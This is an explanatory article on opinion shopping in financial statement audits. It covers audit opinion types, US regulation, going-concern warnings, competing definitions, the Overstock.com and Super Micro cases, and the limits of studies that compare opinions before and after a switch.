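# Opinion shopping and auditor switching in financial statement audits

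## How audit opinions and auditor appointments work

Opinion shopping is the practice of choosing, replacing or keeping an auditor to get a more favourable opinion on a company's accounts or a more favourable accounting treatment. It can happen because companies choose and pay the firms that audit them.

A financial statement audit is an examination of a company's annual accounts by an outside accounting firm. Management prepares the balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and notes, and makes the estimates they rely on, such as how many customers will never pay or how long a factory will last. The auditor checks a sample of transactions against contracts, invoices and bank records, observes stock counts, questions the estimates, and then signs a short report. The core of the report is the audit opinion, a conclusion on whether the statements fairly present the company's position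 under the accounting rules. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and does not assess whether the company is a good investment.

Shareholders and lenders rely on the opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. A bank that lends against reported profits has little other evidence to use, and many loan agreements require the borrower to provide audited accounts every year. A bad opinion therefore hurts the company. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, cites earlier studies that link unfavourable opinions to falling share prices and difficulty raising capital, and adds that managers may also lose pay or their jobs.

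In US listed companies, the audit committee, a group of directors on the board, hires the auditor and can dismiss it. The company pays the fee, and the investors who depend on the opinion pay the auditor nothing directly. An auditor who issues an unwelcome opinion therefore displeases a client that could hire another firm the next year.

### The firms and their regulators

Four international networks known as the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) dominate the audits of large companies. According to *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025), published by the FRC, the UK audit regulator, they earned 98% of the audit fees of the FTSE 350 (the largest companies on the London market) in 2024. Twenty-nine of those companies changed auditor that year, all of them from one Big Four firm to another. Small companies can choose among hundreds of local firms, but a very large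 company that is unhappy with its auditor has perhaps three realistic replacements, and fewer if one of them already sells it consulting work that an independent auditor may not provide.

Two bodies regulate this market in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, decides what companies must file and which audit reports it will accept. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors, according to the SEC's description in Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

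Registration limits which audit firms a company can shop among. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), accounts audited by an unregistered firm count as "not audited", and the company must amend its filing at once. If the PCAOB revokes a firm's registration, its clients can no longer use its old reports in new filings and generally need another firm to re-audit those years.

The PCAOB survived an attempt in Congress to eliminate it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). In January 2026 the SEC gave it four new members, including its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY. Its 2026 budget was $362 million, which CFO Dive puts at 9.4% below the year before. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject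 to SEC clearance.

Enforcement has fallen further than the budget. The SEC and the PCAOB together opened 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, and monetary sanctions fell from $52.2 million to $17.9 million, according to figures from the consultancy Brattle Group in Thomson Reuters' *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (2026). The PCAOB's disciplinary powers survived a court challenge on 30 September 2026, when a federal district court ruled in its favour against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*, 2026).

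Inspections are changing too. Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved amendments to the standard underlying this plan on 2 November 2026. The change may matter for opinion shopping because an audit file can show inspectors why an auditor decided against a warning. Inspectors who review the firm's procedures instead may never learn that the auditor considered one.

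### Types of opinion

Auditors can issue five kinds of report, listed here from most to least welcome. The disclaimer is last because the auditor gives no opinion in it.

| Opinion | What the auditor reports | Do SEC staff accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (unqualified) | The statements are fair, and the auditor has nothing to add | Yes |
| Unqualified with explanatory language | The statements are fair, but the auditor adds a paragraph on something readers should know | Yes |
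| Qualified | The statements are fair "except for" a particular departure from the accounting rules, or a particular gap in the audit work | No, apart from rare waivers |
| Adverse | The statements as a whole are not fair | No |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion, usually for want of evidence | No |

The right-hand column follows the SEC manual, and the treatment it describes shapes most of the American research. A company that files accounts with a qualified, adverse or disclaimed opinion has a substantially deficient filing. SEC staff treat the annual report as late, and the company can lose the use of Form S-3, a short registration form for selling new securities. Few companies accept this. Most change the accounts until the auditor can give a clean opinion, or miss the deadline while the two sides argue. Much of the bargaining is therefore over before an opinion becomes public,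 and its effects are in the accounts rather than the opinion.

The remaining visible differences among US registrants' audit reports are mostly in the explanatory paragraphs. Some are harmless, such as those an auditor adds when a company adopts a new accounting principle with a material effect or corrects an old misstatement. The going-concern warning is the one managers fear.

### The going-concern warning

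Accountants normally prepare accounts on the assumption that the company will stay in business. So its machines appear at a value that reflects years of future use, rather than the price a liquidator would get for them. The auditor has to consider whether that assumption is justified.

The auditor first looks for signs of trouble in the evidence already gathered, such as repeated losses, cash running out, a missed loan payment or the loss of a main customer. If these raise substantial doubt about whether the company can continue, the auditor asks management for its plans, such as new borrowing, a share issue or the sale of a division, and judges whether they are likely to work. If substantial doubt remains, the report must contain a going-concern warning. The assessment covers a reasonable period of up to one year from the date of the financial statements, not from the day the auditor signs.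 If a company's year ends in December and the auditor signs in March, the assessment therefore looks ahead at most about nine months.

No rule defines "substantial doubt" as a percentage, so two competent auditors can disagree about the same unfinished refinancing. This latitude gives a worried company a reason to look for another auditor. Auditors have much less freedom over the wording. SEC staff require the phrase "substantial doubt" itself and reject conditional versions, in which the doubt would arise only if some later event went badly. The company must also disclose its difficulties prominently and describe a viable plan for at least the 12 months after the date of the accounts. Without such a plan, it may have to prepare its accounts on a liquidation basis.

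A going-concern opinion is formally an unqualified opinion in the United States. The auditing standard would permit an auditor to qualify or disclaim the opinion over going-concern doubts, but the SEC accepts neither. The auditor instead states that the accounts are fair, which they can be even if the company is failing, and adds the warning in an explanatory paragraph below. Researchers still code the warning as a modified opinion because investors read it as bad news. As a result, "modified" often means little more than "going concern" in US studies. The term covers a broader mix of opinions in countries whose regulators accept qualified ones.

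Going-concern warnings are common. Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*, from the software company that owns the Audit Analytics database of SEC filings, gives a rate of 19.6% for fiscal year 2025, or somewhat over 1,300 warnings in more than 6,700 annual reports. The rate was 36% among small filers and 0.3% among the largest. Research on going-concern opinions is therefore largely research on small, weak companies, and it provides little direct evidence of how a multinational deals with a Big Four firm.

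The *2023 Going Concerns Report* (2023) shows the overall rate of going-concern warnings rising from 18.5% in fiscal 2020 to 24.3% in fiscal 2022, when 1,816 companies received one. Part of that rise came from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money to buy a business and must return it if they don't find one in time. SPACs received 87% of the warnings in the finance industry in 2022. A SPAC near its deadline gets a warning almost automatically, so the increase is weak evidence that auditors had become stricter.

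### The internal control opinion

Auditors of larger US listed companies also give a second opinion, on whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. Controls are the routines that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that nobody may both approve and record a payment. The auditor gives an adverse opinion on controls if it finds a material weakness, which is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting through.

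Unlike an adverse opinion on the accounts, an adverse opinion on controls does not make a filing deficient. An auditor may find poor controls, do extra checking, and still conclude that the year's figures are fair. The SEC manual requires the auditor to disclose whether the weakness affected the opinion on the accounts. The manual waives the auditor's opinion on controls for non-accelerated filers (the SEC's class for companies with a small value of publicly traded shares) and "emerging growth companies" (a category for newer registrants). Small companies therefore receive hardly any of the internal control opinions, but they receive most of the going-concern warnings, so studies of the two draw on rather different populations.

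### How auditors leave

An auditor change begins when the company dismisses the auditor, the auditor resigns, or the auditor completes the current engagement and declines to stand for reappointment. US registrants must report any of these within days, and *Understanding the Auditor Changes database* describes how Ideagen gathers its data from those reports. The difference matters because only a dismissal can be a company's attempt to escape an opinion. An auditor who resigns has more often decided that the client is too risky or pays too little. But the company itself reports which kind of change occurred, and an auditor who expects to be dismissed may resign first.

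Adding the figures in Ideagen's *Auditor Changes Roundup* (2026), for the first quarter, to those in Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup Q2 2026* (2026) gives these totals for the first half of the year:

| Departing auditor | Departures | Dismissals | Resignations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest firms | 124 | 121 | 3 |
| Regional and local firms | 233 | 176 | 57 |
| All firms | 357 | 297 | 60 |

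Companies started 83% of these changes. Auditor resignations were rare at the ten largest firms and made up about a quarter of departures at the rest. PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) reports that an average of 11% of companies changed auditors each year from 2005 to 2024, ranging from 8% to 13%. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor-Hopping Is Rare, but 13 Small Companies Defy the Trend* (2024) counts only thirteen public companies that changed auditors more than seven times in a decade, all with shares below a dollar.

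Most auditor changes have nothing to do with an audit opinion. A growing company may need a firm with offices abroad, and a shrinking one may want a lower fee. *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026), a guide for boards by the law firm Debevoise, lists irreconcilable disagreement alongside planned changes and auditors who do not seek another term.

Some auditor changes involve little choice by the client. Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* for 2025 credits CBIZ CPAs with 168 new clients, 152 of them from Marcum, whose audit business CBIZ had bought. Baker Tilly gained 71, including 63 from its merger with Moss Adams. In the *Auditor changes roundup* for 2024, Means traces gains at several small firms to the collapse of BF Borgers, whose clients all had to find a new auditor. Counting such moves as client decisions will understate how often real decisions involve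 opinion shopping.

### How researchers measure audit quality

Nobody outside the audit can observe directly whether an opinion was the right one. Researchers use substitutes, and each of them can mislead.

Discretionary accruals are the most common substitute when the question concerns profits. An accrual is the gap between profit and cash. Suppose a company sells $1 million of goods in December and the customers will pay in March. The sale adds to December's profit although no cash has come in, and management must estimate how much will never arrive. An estimate of 2% instead of 5% raises profit by $30,000 without changing anything in the bank. To separate ordinary accruals from doubtful ones, researchers typically fit an equation across companies in the same industry and year:

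total accruals = a + b × (change in sales) + c × (property, plant and equipment) + remainder

with each quantity scaled by the company's total assets. The remainder is the discretionary part. A large positive remainder suggests that management chose flattering estimates and the auditor let them pass. It may also mean only that the company has an unusual business, which makes the measure noisy for any single company and more useful as an average over many.

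Restatements are firmer evidence. A company restates when it corrects accounts it has already published, and an error large enough to require this is one that the original audit missed or tolerated. The serious kind, or "Big R" restatement, comes with a public notice that investors should no longer rely on the old figures. PCAOB staff put the rate at about 3% a year. They also found that 29% of companies with such a restatement had changed auditor in the preceding year, compared with the usual 11%. Shopping can produce this pattern, but so can a new auditor who finds the old auditor's mistakes, or a company in trouble that both restates and changes auditor. Not every restatement involves misconduct. The most common subject in 2025, present in 27% of cases according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*, was whether an item counts as debt or equity. The data also leave out errors that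 nobody discovers.

Researchers assess going-concern opinions by comparing them with what happened to the companies afterward. A Type I error is a warning for a company that survives, and a Type II error is the absence of a warning for a company that fails. In an invented group of 1,000 distressed companies, 100 fail within the year, and auditors issue warnings for 300, including 60 of those that fail. The Type II error rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%, and the Type I rate is 240 out of 900, or about 27%. Either rate alone is a poor guide to accuracy, because an auditor who stops giving warnings will have a Type I rate of zero but a Type II rate of 100%.

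The word "error" is also too harsh for the Type I case. An auditor who expresses substantial doubt is not predicting failure, and a company with a one-in-three chance of collapse will usually survive even when the warning was justified. By Ideagen's count, over 70% of the going-concern opinions for fiscal 2025 were repeats from the year before. Each of those companies had survived long enough to file another set of accounts, so most studies would count its earlier warning as a mistake.

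## What counts as opinion shopping

Definitions of opinion shopping differ over whether a company has to change auditor and whether it has to want anything improper. In 1988 the SEC defined it as "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that helps the company meet its reporting aims, even though the treatment might frustrate reliable reporting. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) quotes that wording and contrasts it with the everyday meaning, changing auditors to get a desired opinion. Lennox implicitly uses a third definition in statistical work that tests whether companies keep or change auditor according to which choice is expected to bring the more favourable opinion.

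| | SEC (1988) | Everyday | Lennox's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | An accounting treatment | A better opinion | A better expected opinion |
| Must it change auditor? | No, a search is enough | Yes | No, staying can count |
| Must the accounting be doubtful? | Yes, it must put reliable reporting at risk | No | No |
| How does motive come in? | As part of the definition | As part of the definition | As an inference from many companies' choices |

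The SEC's definition fits the American market well. Most American disputes end in a change to the accounts rather than a bad opinion, so a company gains more from an auditor who accepts its figures than from one who words the report kindly. Suppose a manufacturer wants to count a large January sale in December's profit. It asks three firms, two refuse, and it hires the third, which gives the accounts a clean opinion. Either of the other firms would have done the same once the manufacturer moved the sale back to January, so what it gained by shopping was the extra December profit. The weakness of this definition is that someone has to judge whether the treatment threatened reliable reporting, which is usually what the auditors disagreed about.

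The everyday definition is easier to apply, because auditor changes and opinions are public. It misses the manufacturer above if researchers look only at opinions. It also misses a company that sounds out other audit firms, learns that they would be stricter, and keeps its current auditor.

Keeping a lenient auditor can fit opinion shopping under Lennox's test, just as switching to one can. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of a going-concern warning from its current auditor and a 20% chance from the firm that would replace it. Switching would fit opinion shopping, and staying would fit it if the percentages were reversed. Lennox describes the practice more narrowly than his test does, as managers strategically dismissing auditors to avoid unfavourable opinions, which leaves out companies that stay. The broader reading is more useful because a company with a lenient auditor has the same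 incentive as a company looking for one. The American Accounting Association's summary of later work by Choi's team also treats a switch as only one possible result of shopping.

A drawback of the broad reading is that a company tossing a coin to decide whether to keep its auditor would end up with the more favourable expected opinion half the time. Lennox's approach can therefore show a tendency across thousands of companies, but not why any one of them kept or replaced its auditor.

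### Attempts and successes

A company can shop for an opinion and fail to get it, because the new auditor may be just as strict, or may agree in conversation and change its mind after seeing the books. The SEC's definition covers any search, including a failed one. Studies that look for improved opinions detect only successful shopping, and Choi and colleagues point out that a finding of no improvement could mean either that companies were not shopping or that they were shopping without success. The difference would matter to a regulator, because there is misconduct to deter only in the second case, where auditors are resisting it.

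Successful opinion shopping is also hard to recognise. A company with a clean opinion last year may expect a going-concern warning this year, change auditors, and get another clean opinion. The switch got the company what it wanted, but its published record shows no improvement. Identifying success requires comparing the new auditor's opinion with the counterfactual opinion, the one the incumbent would have given, which is never observed.

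An auditor change can also be mistaken for opinion shopping. For example, a company might change auditors in the spring because its lender wants a better-known firm, then refinance its debt in the summer. If its audit report the following year no longer includes a going-concern warning, the refinancing is enough to explain the improvement.

### Two motives for switching

A client can succeed at opinion shopping without corrupting an auditor. Choi and colleagues separate "switching for a different view" from "switching for impaired independence". In the first, the incumbent auditor has a stricter threshold for a clean opinion, and the client, believing its real condition does not justify a warning, looks for an auditor who honestly agrees. In the second, the client wants an auditor who will give way under pressure.

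Suppose a company has a 40% chance of failing within the year. Its current auditor issues a warning whenever the chance exceeds 30%, while another firm does so only above 50%. No rule attaches a percentage to "substantial doubt", so both thresholds are defensible, and if the company moves to the second firm, it gets a clean opinion that the new auditor believes in. Now suppose the second firm also uses a 30% threshold but signs a clean opinion because it wants the client. In both cases, the public record shows an auditor change followed by a clean opinion.

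Choi and colleagues try to distinguish compromised independence from honest disagreement by looking at audit fees and audit quality after the switch. An auditor who compromises its independence takes on legal and reputational risk, so it should want a higher fee. Its leniency should also extend to the rest of the accounts, leading to larger discretionary accruals and more restatements. An auditor with an honestly different view has no reason to charge a premium, though they make no clear prediction about later audit quality in this case. Their American results point towards impaired independence on average, but many of the individual switches could still reflect honest disagreement.

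They consider the SEC's definition closer to impaired independence than to a different view, which seems right because the definition refers to frustrating reliable reporting. But both categories combine a fact about the client with a fact about the auditor, and one can hold without the other. A manager who wants a pliable auditor may happen to hire an honest one with a high threshold. Another may sincerely believe the company is sound and unknowingly hire a firm that would have signed anything. A regulator therefore needs evidence about the manager's intentions to punish the client, and evidence about the auditor to judge whether the accounts are reliable.

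### Second opinions, lower fees and resignations

Companies may ask another accountant about a hard question, and a well-run company sometimes should. Lennox quotes Espahbodi and Hendrickson, who argued in 1991 that this becomes opinion shopping when managers already want a particular result and only one accounting treatment, usually a less desirable one, can produce it. The accountant who agrees to that treatment then gets the audit as a reward. On this view, whether the manager would accept an unwelcome answer matters more than the form of the question.

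US auditing standards have regulated these consultations since 1986, first through Statement on Auditing Standards No. 50 and now, for public companies, through the PCAOB's AS 6105. The standard applies when an outside accountant reports in writing on how accounting principles apply to a particular transaction, or on the type of opinion a particular company's accounts might receive. It also covers firms bidding for a new client and oral advice that the company intends to use as an important factor in its decision. The accountant has to understand the substance of the transaction, study the relevant rules and precedents, then consult the company's existing auditor with the company's permission.

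Consulting the existing auditor is the most important step. A manager who wants a favourable answer can describe a transaction selectively, and a second accountant who hears only that version may agree in good faith. The existing auditor can supply the missing facts and disclose that it has already reached a different conclusion. The requirement also makes it hard for a company to get a formal second opinion without its auditor knowing. It is much less effective against informal soundings, since an experienced finance director can often guess a firm's position from its other clients' accounts.

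Auditor changes made for a lower fee are the ones most often confused with opinion shopping. In 1984, 523 publicly held US companies changed auditors, 75% more than in 1981, while accounting firms were increasingly competing on price. Neither the SEC's definition nor the everyday one covers a company that leaves only to save money. Lennox's test could still count that company as a shopper if the cheaper firm was also more lenient. Low fees and leniency may go together, because a firm that does less checking can charge less and will find fewer problems. A company that is shopping for an opinion can also give cost as its reason for leaving. Researchers who have judged individual cases have found few clear shoppers. Smith, in a 1986 study cited by Choi and colleagues, suspected opinion shopping in only five of 139 auditor changes that followed a non-clean opinion.

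An auditor's resignation falls outside all three definitions, unless the auditor left only to avoid being dismissed. But the company still has to choose a successor, which gives it a chance to shop even if it did nothing to cause the vacancy.

### Overstock.com in 2009

The online retailer Overstock.com had three auditors in 2009, and Choi and colleagues cite it as their example of an auditor change that raised suspicions of opinion shopping. Its filings are detailed enough to show how much a definition of opinion shopping leaves unresolved.

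In the first change, on 23 March 2009, the audit committee dismissed PwC and chose Grant Thornton, a firm outside the Big Four. The company's *Form 8-K* (2009) of 24 March, the notice a US company files soon after a major event, attributes the choice to a competitive bid. PwC had given clean opinions for 2007 and 2008, and the company reported no disagreements with it. The one reportable event was a material weakness in internal controls during 2008, which management believed it had fixed by the end of the year. The company also stated that nobody had consulted Grant Thornton beforehand about a particular transaction or the opinion it might give. Because its opinions were already clean, the company had no reason to seek a better one unless its directors expected PwC to become stricter in 2009. The bid documents and the audit committee's minutes would show whether the directors expected this.

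The second change followed an open dispute. In 2008, Overstock overpaid a fulfilment partner, a supplier that ships goods directly to customers, by $785,000. It recorded the money as income when it recovered it in early 2009, arguing that it could not have been sure of recovery earlier. The amount was sizeable for a company close to breaking even. The *Form 10-Q* (2009) for the third quarter reports a loss of $2.5 million for the first nine months, which would have been about $3.3 million without the $785,000.

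SEC staff had written to the company about its accounts on 1 October, and on 3 November they asked for more information about the recovery and several other items. On 13 November the audit committee dismissed Grant Thornton before it had finished reviewing the third-quarter figures. The two sides gave different accounts of the dispute:

- In a second *Form 8-K* (2009), filed on 16 November, Overstock reported that Grant Thornton had "revised its earlier position" and now wanted the money recorded as an asset in the 2008 accounts. The company added that PwC still supported the original treatment.
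- Grant Thornton (2009) told the SEC that it had not revised its position. It had first learned of the overpayment in October and, after further documents and discussions, concluded that the company's treatment was wrong. It had taken no position on the 2008 accounts, which it never audited, but it believed that the 2009 quarterly figures needed material changes.
- Overstock's chief executive replied that Grant Thornton had earlier called the treatment "not unreasonable", and had done so after consulting its regional and national offices, according to RTTNews' *Overstock CEO comments on Grant Thornton's letter to SEC*.

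The everyday definition fits the Overstock case poorly. Grant Thornton never issued an audit opinion on the company, so a study of successive annual opinions would compare PwC's last opinion with the next auditor's first and leave out Grant Thornton, the firm at the centre of the dispute. The SEC's definition fits better because the dispute was over an accounting treatment. Overstock would also have met a narrower test. Choi and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Archambeault and DeZoort that treated switches as suspicious if the client had changed auditors repeatedly or had disclosed certain reportable events.

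Other facts fit opinion shopping less well. Overstock had no replacement ready when it dismissed Grant Thornton. It filed its third-quarter report without an auditor's review and warned investors that it might lose access to the short registration form for selling securities. A company that had already found a compliant auditor would have had little reason to accept those consequences, although a company acting in anger or haste might have accepted them anyway. If PwC still supported the treatment, Overstock could also point to a large firm that honestly disagreed with Grant Thornton.

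Reuters' *Overstock retains KPMG after firing prior auditor* reported that Overstock hired KPMG about six weeks after the dismissal. KPMG was to audit the 2009 accounts and review the first three quarters of that year, the third of which no auditor had yet reviewed. On 29 January 2010 the audit committee decided, on management's recommendation, to restate. An amended quarterly report, the *Form 10-Q/A*, lists the accounting for payments to fulfilment partners among the errors. *Overstock.com to Restate Earnings* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the company's notice, gives the affected period as the first quarter of 2008 to the third quarter of 2009. So if Overstock wanted an auditor who would accept its figures unchanged, it failed to get one.

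The failure does not establish Overstock's motive. Under the SEC's definition, the important evidence would be what the audit committee expected on 13 November from the next firm, and whether anyone asked KPMG or other candidates about the $785,000 before the appointment. Lennox's test would instead require an estimate of the opinion each firm would have given on the full 2009 accounts. On the public record, the November dismissal looks like an attempt to escape an accounting judgment, but there is little evidence that Overstock was also searching for a more agreeable auditor.

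### Super Micro in 2024

EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, in October 2024, partway through an audit. EY had raised concerns about governance, transparency and internal controls in late July, and the board had appointed a special committee to investigate, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (2024). Information from that review led EY to question the company's commitment to integrity and ethical values, AP's *Super Micro Computer’s shares plunge after accounting firm resigns* reported. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* quotes the resignation letter, in which EY wrote that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it and was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management".

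The departure was not opinion shopping under any of the three definitions. EY resigned, and the company disagreed with the decision, according to Moomoo's summary of the filing, *Super Micro Computer 8-K current report*. The shares fell by about a third when the news came out, which a company would not choose as a way to improve its audit report. Evidence of a private threat, such as a message telling EY it would lose the audit if it kept asking questions, could change this reading. The company's public objection to the resignation makes such a threat less likely but does not rule it out.

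BNN Bloomberg's *Super Micro delays another filing after auditor's resignation* (2024) reported that the company was still looking for a new auditor in mid-November. It needed a firm willing to take on a client that EY had just refused to vouch for. Accepting such a client doesn't show that a firm is lenient, since a careful firm might do the work for a high fee and with extra checks. The SEC's definition would apply only if Super Micro chose its next auditor because the firm was ready to support accounting that might mislead investors. To establish that, an investigator would need to know what Super Micro asked the candidates and which of them it turned down.

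## Comparing opinions before and after a switch

Researchers first tested for opinion shopping by comparing the outgoing auditor's last opinion with the incoming auditor's first. Their argument had two premises:

1. If companies successfully shop for opinions by changing auditor, their opinions after a change should be cleaner than their opinions before it.
2. On average, they are no cleaner.

The evidence that companies' audit opinions do not improve after a switch is fairly consistent, though some of it rests on small samples. Researchers concluded from it that opinion shopping fails or that hardly anyone attempts it. That conclusion is less well supported, because successful shopping need not improve a company's published record.

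### Leaving after a bad opinion

Companies do change auditors more often after a bad opinion, but early evidence suggested that few large ones did so. *How Independent Are the Independent Auditors* covers 1,800 audits of 600 companies from 1971 to 1973 by the Big Eight, the group that later shrank to the Big Four. The auditors qualified about 250 of the opinions (14%) on substantive grounds. There were only 23 auditor changes in those three years, and most involved companies that had outgrown a small firm. Even if every change had followed a qualified opinion, more than nine in ten qualified opinions would not have led to a change. There were too few changes to usefully compare the opinions before and after them.

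Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies in a random sample of SEC registrants switched auditors more often after a qualified opinion. "Qualified" had a wider meaning then, because US auditors often expressed doubt about an unresolved matter, such as a lawsuit or the company's survival, by qualifying the opinion "subject to" the outcome. The profession abolished that form in 1988 and moved such warnings into explanatory paragraphs, so many of the qualified opinions in these early studies resemble today's going-concern opinions.

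Studies in other countries mostly agree. Craswell found a link between qualified opinions and switching in Australia in 1988, and *A note on audit qualifications and switches* (1992) reports one for Hong Kong companies between 1981 and 1988. But *Incidence of Qualified Opinions and the Effects on Auditor Switching* found no relationship among companies listed in Kuala Lumpur, possibly because many of the qualifications there were fairly mild.

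A link between modified opinions and switching is weak evidence of opinion shopping. Small and financially distressed companies receive more modified opinions, and they also change auditors more often. A company that is running out of cash may want a cheaper audit whatever its last opinion was. Its managers may also switch because they are angry with the auditor, without expecting the next one to give a better opinion.

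### What the new auditor decides

Companies with modified opinions may switch auditors more often than those with clean opinions without getting better opinions as a result. In a hypothetical group of 1,100 companies, 1,000 have clean opinions and 100 have modified ones. Eighty of the companies with clean opinions (8%) change auditors, as do 20 of those with modified opinions (20%). The following year, 70% of the companies with modified opinions receive another one, whether they switched auditors (14 of 20) or kept the same one (56 of 80).

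Chow and Rice found that companies switching after a qualified opinion did not tend to receive more clean opinions afterward, although they described this part of their evidence as limited. The Hong Kong study also concluded that switching was unlikely to produce an unqualified report. Krishnan and Stephens studied the question with American data in *Evidence on opinion shopping from audit opinion conservatism* (1995). Choi and colleagues list that paper, Krishnan's 1994 work on auditors' reporting thresholds, and a 1998 study by Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama among those that found no improvement in the year after a switch.

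Chow and Rice also checked which audit firms the switching companies chose. Companies shopping for opinions might be expected to choose firms that qualified a smaller share of their opinions, but the switching companies showed no systematic tendency to do so. This is weaker evidence against shopping than it appears, because a firm's overall rate depends on its clients as well as its standards. Suppose one firm has 100 clients, 40 of them in distress, and qualifies its opinions on half of the distressed ones. Its rate is 20%. Another firm has 100 clients, ten of them in distress, and qualifies its opinions on all ten. Its rate is 10%, but a distressed company is more likely to get a clean opinion from the first firm.

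The same problem affects comparisons between large and small audit firms. In Hong Kong, small firms issued more qualified reports than large ones, which could mean that they were stricter or that they had weaker clients. Lennox found no significant difference between large and small firms in the United States, and suggests that large firms may be stricter but that this may be offset because the companies that most deserve a modified opinion go to small firms.

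Smith counted five suspected opinion shoppers among 139 auditor switches. This count leaves out companies that expected their first warning and switched auditors before receiving it, though they had at least as strong a reason to shop. It is therefore a poor estimate of how common opinion shopping was among all auditor changes.

### When the opinion and the switch affect each other

Most of this early work treated the opinion as the cause and the switch as the effect. In *Hubungan Dua Arah (Simultaneous) Antara Pergantian Akuntan dan Pendapat Audit*, a study of companies on the Jakarta Stock Exchange, Lubis (2000) points to theoretical work in which a possible switch also affects the opinion, because an auditor who believes a client may leave is less likely to issue a qualified opinion.

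If auditors give clean opinions to clients who would otherwise leave, the switching rate can understate how strongly clients react to modified opinions. Suppose 100 companies deserve a modified opinion, and 20 of them would leave over one. If the auditors modify all 100 opinions, 20% of the companies switch. If the auditors instead give clean opinions to 15 of those 20, who then stay, 85 companies get a modified opinion and five of them leave. The switching rate after a modified opinion falls to about 6%, although the clients are just as ready to leave as before. A researcher could wrongly conclude that clients don't punish auditors for modified opinions.

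In 1996, Krishnan, Krishnan and Stephens addressed this problem in *The Simultaneous Relation Between Auditor Switching and Audit Opinion*, where they modelled the two decisions together. A joint model of this kind has two equations:

chance of a switch = f(opinion, other reasons to change auditor)

chance of a modified opinion = g(likelihood of a switch, financial condition)

To separate the effect of opinions on switching from the effect of switching on opinions, researchers need one variable that directly affects only the decision to switch and another that directly affects only the opinion. Rapid growth might serve as the first if it makes a company want a bigger auditor but gives its present auditor no reason to modify the opinion. Such variables are hard to find because most facts about a company's finances matter to both decisions.

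Joint modelling better estimates the link between opinions and departures, but it doesn't show what opinion the old auditor would have given if the company had stayed. The first premise of the before-and-after argument depends on that opinion.

### Why the comparison misses successful shopping

A company's condition changes between one audit and the next, so last year's opinion is a poor substitute for the one the old auditor would have given this year. In the invented examples below, the old auditor issues a going-concern warning when the chance of failure exceeds 30% and disclaims an opinion when it exceeds 50%. The new auditor's thresholds are 40% and 70%. All four companies switch auditors between the two years.

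| Company | Chance of failure, year 1 to year 2 | Old auditor, year 1 | New auditor, year 2 | Old auditor, had it stayed | Published change | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% to 60% | Warning | Warning | Disclaimer | None | Yes |
| B | 10% to 35% | Clean | Clean | Warning | None | Yes |
| C | 45% to 20% | Warning | Clean | Clean | Better | No |
| D | 10% to 45% | Clean | Warning | Warning | Worse | No |

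Company A has the same modified opinion before and after the switch, so a researcher would record a failed attempt or no attempt. But by switching, it avoided a disclaimer, which the SEC would not have accepted. Only Company C's opinion improves, and either auditor would have given it a clean opinion because it recovered. Across the four companies, one opinion improves and one worsens, so the average change is zero even though two of the companies gained by switching.

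Cases exactly like A are rare in the United States. Lennox found only 13 disclaimers among 19,273 opinions from 1996 to 1998. Cases like B probably matter more, since most companies start with a clean opinion and most of the modified opinions in his data were going-concern warnings.

Opinions also tend to repeat. Lennox estimated how strongly with a probit model, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form:

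probability of a modified opinion = Φ(1.95 × last year's opinion + everything else)

Last year's opinion counts as 1 if it was modified and 0 if it was clean, and Φ is the normal curve that converts the total into a probability. Under the model, a company with a 5% chance of a modified opinion after a clean one would have about a 62% chance if last year's opinion had been modified. The "everything else" term already includes profitability, debt, liquidity, default, size and growth. The remaining persistence probably comes partly from troubles these measures miss, such as a long-running lawsuit, which a new auditor would also have to consider. Some may come from an auditor's reluctance to withdraw a warning, which a company could escape by switching. The before-and-after comparison can't separate these two causes.

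Recovery creates the opposite error. When a study starts with companies that have modified opinions and classifies later opinions only as clean or modified, the opinions can only stay the same or improve. Some companies will recover and get clean opinions from whoever audits them, so a simple count would show improvement after switching even if nobody had shopped. The natural remedy is to compare companies that switched with others that also had modified opinions but kept their auditor.

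Lennox mainly criticises the American studies for ignoring companies that kept their auditor. In his British data, leaving those companies out led to the mistaken conclusion that opinion shopping did not occur. Adding them as a comparison group helps account for companies whose finances recover, but some of the problem remains because keeping an auditor is also a choice. Suppose two companies each have a 35% chance of failure. One already has an auditor who warns only above 40%, so it stays. The other has an auditor who warns above 30%, so it moves to the more lenient firm. Both get clean opinions, so the comparison shows no advantage from switching, even though both companies ended up with the more favourable auditor.

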